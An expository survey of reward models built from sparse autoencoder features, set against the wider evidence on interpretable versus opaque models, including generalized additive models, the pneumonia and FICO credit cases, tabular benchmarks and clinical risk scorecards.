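# Reward models built from sparse interpretable features, and whether they cost accuracy

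## How reward models work and how one can be built from readable features

A reward model gives a single score to an answer to a prompt. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and AI developers then use its scores to train language models such as chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Because the scores determine which answers training reinforces, a fault in the reward model can lead to a recurring fault in the chatbot's answers.

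Most reward models are large neural networks whose scores nobody can break down into understandable parts. Some researchers propose replacing them with models that compute the score as a sum, in which each term stands for something a person can name, such as "cites a source". Researchers don't yet know whether such a model can predict people's preferences as well as an opaque one.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and train the language model to produce answers that rate higher. Today's systems also go through other kinds of training. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the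 answer, developers often use the result of that check as the reward. RLHF covers what no program can check, which Lambert describes as mostly style and subtle preferences.

### Learning a score from choices

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing, explaining and proposing a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label shows that the polite answer was preferred, but it doesn't include a grade for either answer or a reason for the choice.

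To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the Bradley–Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that a person perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Under this model, judges can be inconsistent, but all their choices are based on a single scale.

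Training adjusts r so as to make the recorded choices likely. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When the rejected answer scores higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. Because scores can shift in this way, according to Zeng and colleagues, preference data determine a unique reward function only after someone fixes the score of a reference answer.

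A reward model is usually built from a language model. Text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode the text processed so far. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a reward head, the last part of the model, which turns activations into the score. The standard head multiplies each number in the final list by a weight and adds up the results. Every tool in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models (Nadaf, 2026), relies on the score being this weighted sum. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nadaf examines, the final list has 4,096 numbers.

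So the score of an opaque reward model is already a weighted sum. It is hard to interpret because the 4,096 numbers being summed are unlabeled, and none of them has to correspond to a property such as honesty or length.

### From the score to the policy

The literature calls the language model in training the policy. Developers want a policy that earns high scores without straying too far from the model they began with, which serves as the reference. Zeng and colleagues write the goal as

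maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

policy(y | x) is proportional to reference(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by half a point, the higher-scoring one becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. Small errors in a reward model can therefore cause large changes in behavior.

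Nobody can compute this solution directly, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Practical algorithms approximate it by sampling answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The older proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate the expected score, and it limits the size of each step. In both algorithms, the policy receives only a number from the reward model. Training reinforces whatever raises that number, and developers can't tell from the number whether it was something they meant to reward.

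### Sparse autoencoders

A sum of nameable parts needs a translation of the activations into such parts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. An encoder takes the activations h and computes a strength for each dictionary feature. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from those strengths alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

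z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b is a learned offset, z is the list of strengths and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each dictionary feature has its own column in D, which is a direction in the space of activations. ĥ combines a few of these directions, weighted by their strengths in z. The TopK rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, for example, strengths of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 1.4 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between h and ĥ.

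An older version uses a penalty instead of a fixed k. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues object that the penalty also shrinks the strengths that should stay large. The penalty also needs tuning, whereas TopK sets the number of active features directly.

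People can often recognize what a dictionary entry represents because the autoencoder can use only k entries for any one text, so it reconstructs well when its entries match patterns that recur across many texts, and people can often name such patterns. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards reconstruction and never uses the name of a concept. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly while having no structure at all. They also found that many features in a large dictionary can stop activating altogether. This happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures, and to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 with them.

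After training, a dictionary feature is identified only by a number. To find out what it represents, researchers collect texts in which it activates strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The model's short description is the feature label.

### The additive reward

An additive reward model applies its head to the strengths z instead of the raw activations:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … = Σ wᵢzᵢ

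Zhang, Shi and colleagues use this sum in their model SARM (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025). They train the weights with the same Bradley–Terry loss and preference pairs as before, so they don't need new kinds of labels.

A more general form gives each feature a curve in place of a single weight:

r(x, y) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … = Σ fᵢ(zᵢ)

This is a generalized additive model, a long-established tool in statistics. Each curve depends on only one feature, so it can represent that one apology is welcome and five are tiresome, but not that a citation matters more in a medical answer than in a poem. If this restriction reduces accuracy, such combinations of features are an obvious place to look for the loss. The loss may still be small, because the dictionary may contain a single feature for citations in medical answers.

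Here is a small case with three features and one weight for each.

| Feature label | Weight | Strength in A | Adds to A | Strength in B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cites a source | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| apologizes | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| agrees with the user | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| **Score** | | | **0.7** | | **1.2** |

The predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(0.7 − 1.2) = σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. The table shows that B wins entirely on agreement with the user. Removing the apology from A would raise its score only to 1.0 and the probability to 0.45, so B would still rank first. Setting the weight on agreement to zero would raise the probability to 0.67 and reverse the ranking. A curve that capped the credit for agreement at 0.6 would also put A narrowly ahead, at 0.52. Developers would have none of these options with an opaque reward model that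 produced the same two scores.

Suppose the annotator actually chose A. One training step (gradient descent with a step size of 0.1) raises the weight on citations from 0.5 to about 0.62 and lowers the weight on agreement from 0.8 to about 0.71. It also moves the weight on apologies from −0.3 to about −0.24 because A contained one, even though the annotator may have disliked it. Over many pairs, these accidental changes tend to cancel out, but if apologies and citations usually appear together in the data, the fit cannot cleanly separate their effects. A feature can therefore gain weight because it often appears in preferred answers, even if people don't prefer the feature itself.

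Some weights are estimated from very little data. When both answers in a pair have a feature to the same degree, the feature's contributions cancel in the difference between their scores, so the pair provides no information about that feature's weight. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular or equally traditional, the dataset cannot show which outlook people favor, however many pairs it contains.

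### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" for three different properties of such a model, and a model can have some of them without the others.

An additive reward model has a readable sum, meaning that each feature's contribution is a separate number and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Other designs that use sparse autoencoders lack this property. Liu and colleagues measure how far an answer's activations point along 256 dictionary directions, then feed the 256 numbers into a small neural network with 512 hidden units, so the score is no longer a sum of the inputs, even if the inputs have names. Researchers can also attach an autoencoder to a finished opaque reward model and split its score afterwards, but Nadaf shows that the parts then match the score only approximately, because the reconstruction misses some of the activation.

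How easily a person can read a model's feature contributions also depends on how many features are active. Movva and colleagues use dictionaries of 32 features, with about four active for any pair, which is few enough to take in at a glance. In one configuration of Zhang and colleagues' model, the TopK rule keeps 144 of roughly 49,000 features. Each of the 144 contributions is exact, but few people would read them all for one answer, let alone for thousands.

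A feature's label may not describe it accurately. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common automated test because it covers the cases where the feature is active, but it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. If a reward model gave this feature a negative weight, a reader relying on the label would wrongly conclude that the model penalizes the word "stop" in general.

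Movva and colleagues check their labels more directly. They give a language model only a feature's label, ask which of two answers has more of that feature, and correlate its choices with the feature's actual values across 300 pairs. They keep the labels whose correlation is statistically significant. This filter is useful but lenient, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to pass. They call the labels incomplete and treat them as a starting point for looking at examples.

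Even a model with all three properties is readable only in its final sum. The strengths in that sum come from a language model with billions of parameters, which remains as opaque as before. In the example, a reader can see that "cites a source" has strength 2.0 in answer A, but not how the earlier layers produced the 2.0 or whether an invented citation would have scored just as high.

### Measuring the accuracy cost

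The drop in accuracy is how much worse the interpretable model predicts than an opaque one given the same data and base model. Researchers usually measure performance as the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, or as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but no model reaches 1 because annotators disagree.

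How much accuracy sparse features appear to lose depends heavily on the model they are compared with. Movva and colleagues predict preferences from their sparse features with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model that they fine-tuned from the language model Llama-3.2-3B reaches 0.766, so the sparse features achieve about 67% of its improvement over guessing. They achieve 84% of the improvement of the dense text embeddings they were built from, which implies an AUC of roughly 0.70 for the embeddings. The sparse features therefore trail the embeddings by about 0.03 and the fine-tuned model by about 0.09. The smaller gap is the better estimate of the loss from using only sparse features, because both predictors start from the same representation of the text. The larger gap also includes the benefits of a different base model and of fine-tuning it.

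A fair comparison therefore holds four things fixed.

- **Base model.** Both reward models should grow out of the same language model, and training should be free to alter the same parts of it.
- **Depth.** Both heads should read the same layer. When Zhang and colleagues moved theirs from layer 7 to layer 14 of a 28-layer network, the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 36 to 63. A mismatch in depth could easily hide or imitate an accuracy cost.
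- **Training data.** Both should learn from the same preference pairs, and preferably at more than one scale. Liu and colleagues trained all their competitors on about 1,000 labeled examples, a setting that probably favors a small head over a network with many more parameters to fit.
- **Test set.** Both should face the same held-out pairs, and the kind of pair matters. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their figures are for subjective conversations, and the cost on factual questions could be quite different.

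Taking an opponent's result from a public leaderboard fixes only the test set.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is built from readable features, and whether the loss is worth accepting. Some have long argued that interpretable models often lose no accuracy, citing generalized additive models and scorecards with a few whole-number points that doctors can add up by hand. Researchers who build additive reward models from sparse autoencoders make a similar case for language models, while others prefer to choose named features rather than discover them. Skeptics reply that restricting the model this way does reduce accuracy, or that developers should keep the opaque reward model and inspect it with separate tools. Researchers also disagree about whether people who read the weights can find what is wrong with a reward model, and whether a readable score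 still tracks quality once a policy is trained to maximize it.

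## The case that interpretable models need not be less accurate

The argument that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones predates additive reward models. It comes from work on loans, hospital patients and criminal records, where the data are tables with one row per person and one column per measurement, such as age or income. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Much of the evidence concerns generalized additive models, which have the same form as a reward model with one curve per feature.

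### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She writes that complex models often have no advantage, especially on data that are "structured, with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features". After preprocessing, neural networks and combinations of many decision trees (random forests and boosted trees) often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. She agrees that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, which arrive as raw pixels and sound files.

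Rudin thinks some interpretability may be possible without losing accuracy, even for images. Her example is a bird classifier with an extra final layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. The classifier adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, much as an additive reward model adds up weighted features to score a response. According to Rudin, image networks with this kind of layer have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

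Rudin also distrusts the comparisons that seem to show a trade-off. Some compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a modern neural network. Journals often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to pick favorable datasets and to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. People who publish interpretable models have the same incentive, so their comparisons deserve suspicion too.

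The usual alternative is to keep the black box and explain it with a separate, simpler model. Rudin objects that such explanations are unfaithful. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs may rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

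An additive reward model avoids this problem in its sum, but its feature labels can be unfaithful in the same way.

Rudin's last argument is that readable models can raise accuracy because people who read them find errors in the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. However, power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions. A benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure this kind of gain. But a team could train an opaque model on the corrected data and keep the gain, so the example is clearer support for building a readable model during development than for deploying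 one.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman believed that accurate models usually have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that his observation undermines this belief, because if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

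Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a tolerance θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best model's error rate is 0.20 and θ is 0.01, every model with an error rate up to 0.21 belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of F.

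The argument also depends on simple models being able to approximate complex ones. Suppose every model in F has a simpler model within a distance δ of it, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning some model together with everything within δ of it. The simpler model near the center of that ball is then in the set, so it is almost as accurate as the best model in F. If the set contains several separate balls, it contains several simple models.

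Both suppositions can fail. A sum of curves cannot closely approximate a function that depends mainly on combinations of features, however many good models there are. The size of the Rashomon set is also hard to measure directly. As a simple check, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms. Similar performance without overfitting is a sign that the set is large. They also fitted decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public datasets. In every dataset, as complexity increased, the training error fell at first and then leveled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank.

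The theorem shows only that a simple model exists. Finding it can be computationally very hard, and a model that is simple in the mathematical sense, such as a polynomial of lower degree, may not be readable to a person.

Noisy labels make a large Rashomon set more likely. Semenova and colleagues describe the process in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next. Complex models then fit accidents of the training sample and do worse on held-out data, so the analyst switches to a simpler, smaller class of models, where a larger share comes close to the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the analyst has to simplify even if a complex process generated the data.

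A short calculation shows another effect of noise. Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability η, so that a perfect predictor scores 1 − η. A simpler model disagrees with the perfect one on a share d of cases, and the noise makes it look right on some of them by luck. Its measured accuracy is lower by

d × (1 − 2η).

If the models disagree on 5% of cases, the measured accuracy gap is 5 percentage points with clean labels, 3 points when 20% of labels are wrong and 1 point when 40% are wrong. The simpler model makes the same errors each time, but noisier labels hide more of the gap.

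In a 2025 essay, Rudin separates noisy problems from problems in which the input determines the label. A photograph is enough to determine whether it shows a chair, but two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. She counts computer vision and language processing as problems without noise, and says that complex neural networks dominate in those areas. Preference prediction doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its inputs are texts but its labels come from people who disagree.

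### How a generalized additive model learns its curves

Rudin suggests that Breiman may have seen a trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were mostly linear. In a linear model, each extra year of age must change the risk of reoffending by the same amount, but the risk should fall with age and then level off, a shape that a generalized additive model (GAM) can represent.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, wrote the model as

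g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is a probability when the outcome is yes or no. The link function g maps it to a scale where the contributions can sum to any value. For probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Each curve averages zero over the data, so β₀ is the baseline and no constant can be shifted from one curve to another. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

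Statisticians have traditionally built the curves from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and fitted them by balancing prediction error against how much the curves wiggle. Caruana and colleagues instead used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Software called the explainable boosting machine (EBM) made this approach widely available.

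Suppose an EBM is to predict deaths in a group of patients of whom 11% died. It learns in small steps:

1. All curves start flat, so every patient gets a predicted risk of 0.11.
2. The algorithm subtracts the prediction from the outcome. The remainder is 0.89 for each patient who died and −0.11 for each survivor.
3. It fits a small tree to these remainders, and the tree may split only on age. If patients over 70 died more often than predicted, the tree gives them a positive value. The algorithm adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve.
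4. It recomputes the remainders and does the same for the next feature, such as heart rate. After the last feature it returns to age, and it repeats the cycle many times.

Because each tree uses one feature, the age trees add up to a single step-shaped curve. Ordinary boosted trees can split on several features within one tree, which lets them learn interactions but leaves no separate curve for age. The small steps matter when features are correlated. If the algorithm finished the age curve before starting on the number of other diseases, the age curve would include some of the effect of those diseases.

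Caruana and colleagues repeated the whole fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, a technique called bagging. Bagging reduces overfitting, and the spread across the resamples gives an error bar for each part of a curve. The finished curves are the model itself, so the explanations they give are exact, as Greenwell notes in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*.

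An extended version, called GA2M, lets the effect of one feature depend on another by adding terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The algorithm first fits the best ordinary GAM. It then ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors, and adds the top k pairs. Cross-validation, which tests each choice on data left out of the fit, determines k. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and color showing the pair's contribution.

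This procedure is practical for tables with dozens of features. A dictionary of 49,000 sparse-autoencoder features has about 1.2 billion possible pairs, so an additive reward model would need a way to narrow the search.

### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but on another their lead was only about 0.02.

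Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset two decades later. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features for each, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, using another dataset with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of features.

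| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On pneumonia, both additive models did better than the opaque ones. On readmission, GA2M tied with boosted trees, and the plain GAM scored 0.004 lower. The pneumonia GA2M used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, so a person can inspect it in 56 plots.

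The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression implies an AUC of roughly 0.86, about equal to GA2M's. Logistic regression was already close to the networks on this dataset, so the other dataset, where the gap was 0.09, would have been a harder test.

The 1990s researchers never used the neural networks on patients, because of a rule they found in a less accurate model made of readable rules. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern.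 They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression and gave up some accuracy.

GA2M learned the asthma pattern too, but in a separate term that a doctor can set to zero or redraw. Its plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect these patterns have a similar cause. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the 1990s rules had missed the problems with chest pain and heart disease, and that he believes the neural network had learned them.

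Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC on this dataset, because the asthmatics in the test set also received intensive care. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the model is safe for deciding whom to admit. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

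### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, held a public competition in explainable machine learning. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 features each. Entrants had to predict whether an applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions. According to Rudin, the organizers asked for a black-box model with an explanation because they didn't expect an interpretable model to be possible.

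Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model anyway, and FICO gave it a recognition award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model. It cuts each feature at several thresholds and assigns points for each one. For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is 33 falls below all four thresholds for that feature and gets 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. Adding a constant of −1.094 brings the total to 1.799. Across a feature's range, the totals form a stepped curve, as in a GAM. Where risk should fall as a feature rises, the fit allows no negative points at the thresholds, so the predicted risk can't rise with the feature.

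The team then sorted the 23 features into 10 groups, or subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each subscale produces its own probability of default, and a second layer combines them:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + the sum of the curves in subscale k)

risk = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the weights αₖ cannot be negative. Because of the second σ layer, the features don't simply add up, but a reader can follow the calculation from each feature to its subscale and then to the final risk.

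In tenfold cross-validation, this two-layer model had an average AUC of 0.806. A single-layer version, which is a plain additive model, had 0.805. The best opaque models, the boosted-tree program XGBoost and a small neural network, each had 0.800. The two-layer model's lead of 0.006 over the opaque models is small compared with the standard deviation between folds, about 0.025, so the result is best read as a tie.

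The opaque models reached 0.800 only when they received the thresholded features that Chen and colleagues had prepared for their own model. On the original features, XGBoost scored 0.782 and the same neural network 0.750. This fits Rudin's claim that good features matter more than the choice of algorithm. In its original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team also says that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data after a little work on the features. But boosted trees choose their own thresholds, so they should gain little from ready-made ones. XGBoost's gain of 0.018 may mean that the runs on the original features were not well tuned.

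An even simpler model, with two rules of three conditions each, won first place. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on the software behind it, reports an accuracy of 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. When Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-learning method, its accuracy was 71% but its AUC was only 0.621, partly because such rules sort applicants into just two groups and so can't rank them finely. On the same data, a readable model can therefore look slightly worse or much worse than other models, depending on whether they are compared by accuracy or AUC.

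### Recent comparisons on tabular data

The pneumonia and FICO results each come from a few datasets and from the people who developed the additive models. Broader comparisons have since appeared. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data, a wording that allows for a small average loss.

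A larger benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), does find an average loss in accuracy. *TabArena* examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, including the FICO data. It tested 16 types of model, including the EBM. The table shows some of the results after tuning, with each entry averaging several differently tuned copies of a model.

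| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | additive | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | many trees | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | additive, straight lines | 919 | 30.6% |

Elo ratings summarize how often one model beats another. The EBM trails LightGBM by 240 points, so LightGBM should beat it on about 80% of datasets. The EBM should beat linear models on about 90%. The last column compares each model's error with that of the best model on the same dataset, averaged over all 51 datasets. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

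These percentages correspond to fairly small differences in AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.800 on a typical dataset, LightGBM would have about 0.813, RealMLP 0.817 and logistic regression 0.753. This is only a rough guide, because the averages also include tasks with other error measures. Still, the EBM's curves appear to recover most of the accuracy that logistic regression loses by fitting straight lines, leaving a gap of between 0.01 and 0.02 in AUC. That gap is larger than Rudin implies by calling the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", though many users would accept it.

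The EBM normally includes pairwise terms, so a purely additive model would probably have trailed by more in this test. Erickson and colleagues also gave the models the existing features, whereas Rudin claims equal performance only after people have preprocessed the data and built meaningful features. She thinks they should then use what they learn from an interpretable model to improve the data further. This kind of benchmark doesn't test her claim. But better features could also help the opaque models, so it isn't clear that they would close the gap.

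The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. On small tables, GAMs now face stronger competition from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. One of these, TabPFNv2, outperformed its competitors by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features. Lenders, who have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, also still face a choice between accuracy and interpretability. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes more accurate but less interpretable tree ensembles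 displacing logistic regression.

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that predicts each new case from a weighted average of known cases, so users can look up the cases behind a prediction. In tests on 55 datasets, the most accurate settings spread the weight over the equivalent of 11 to 29% of the training cases, which may be too many to read. Concentrating the weight on fewer cases lowers accuracy. Still, with similar numbers of cases, the method was about 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary nearest-neighbor prediction, because it measures similarity with the foundation model's learned representation. Additive reward models also combine an opaque representation with a readable last step. TabArena doesn't test how well this works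 for language, because Erickson and colleagues excluded tables of features extracted from text.

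## What clinical scorecards show about simple additive scores

Scorecards restrict an additive model even further than a GAM does, so if simple additive models lose much accuracy, the loss should be easiest to see in scorecards. A card has a handful of inputs, usually yes-or-no questions, and assigns each a whole number of points. The user adds the points and looks up the total in a table of risks. The method dates to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners up to 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole.

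### How a scorecard is made

Expert panels design some scorecards, such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke (Ustun and Rudin, 2016, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*). It assigns one point each to heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points to an earlier stroke. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, and the maximum of 6 to 18.2%.

For other cards, an analyst fits a logistic regression to data, keeps a few inputs and rounds their weights. Rounding can badly distort the model. In an example from *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which makes the first three inputs count equally and removes the last three. Many analysts therefore scale the weights up before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This saves some of the small weights, but it inflates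 the totals and makes the predicted risks too extreme. When Ustun and Rudin predicted who earned over $50,000 in US census data, the risks from such a card were off by an average of 19.5 percentage points. Their own method reduced the error to 2.6 points and raised the AUC from 0.813 to 0.854.

That method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole numbers directly:

minimize: average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + C × (number of inputs used)

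Here y is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, s is the total number of points plus a constant, and C is the penalty for each input used. Each input's points must be a whole number, for example from −5 to 5. The first term is the loss that reward models use for preference pairs, with y·s in place of the difference between two scores.

With ten inputs, there are about 26 billion ways to assign the points. RiskSLIM divides them into regions and calculates the lowest loss possible in each. If that loss is higher than that of the best card found so far, it discards the region. Once no regions remain, the best card is provably optimal on the training data. If the search stops early, the program reports how far from optimal the card might be. Ustun and Rudin tried this on six public datasets, with at most five inputs and 20 minutes for each. They proved two of the cards optimal, but the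 possible gap for a spam filter was still 28%.

Such a proof helps measure how much accuracy is lost by using the card format. A card can perform badly because its format is too restrictive or because the search missed a better card, and the proof rules out the second explanation.

FasterRisk gives up the proof in exchange for speed, and usually finishes within minutes. It works in three steps:

1. It builds a model with fractional weights by adding one input at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage.
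2. It collects other models that use different inputs but have nearly the same loss.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by a range of constants and rounds them one at a time, choosing whichever direction keeps the loss low.

Multiplying the six weights above by 2, for example, gives 2.9, 1.74, 1.66, 0.94, 0.46 and 0.30. Even ordinary rounding turns these into 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves the order of the first four. The card divides the total by 2 before converting it into a risk, so the larger points don't exaggerate the prediction.

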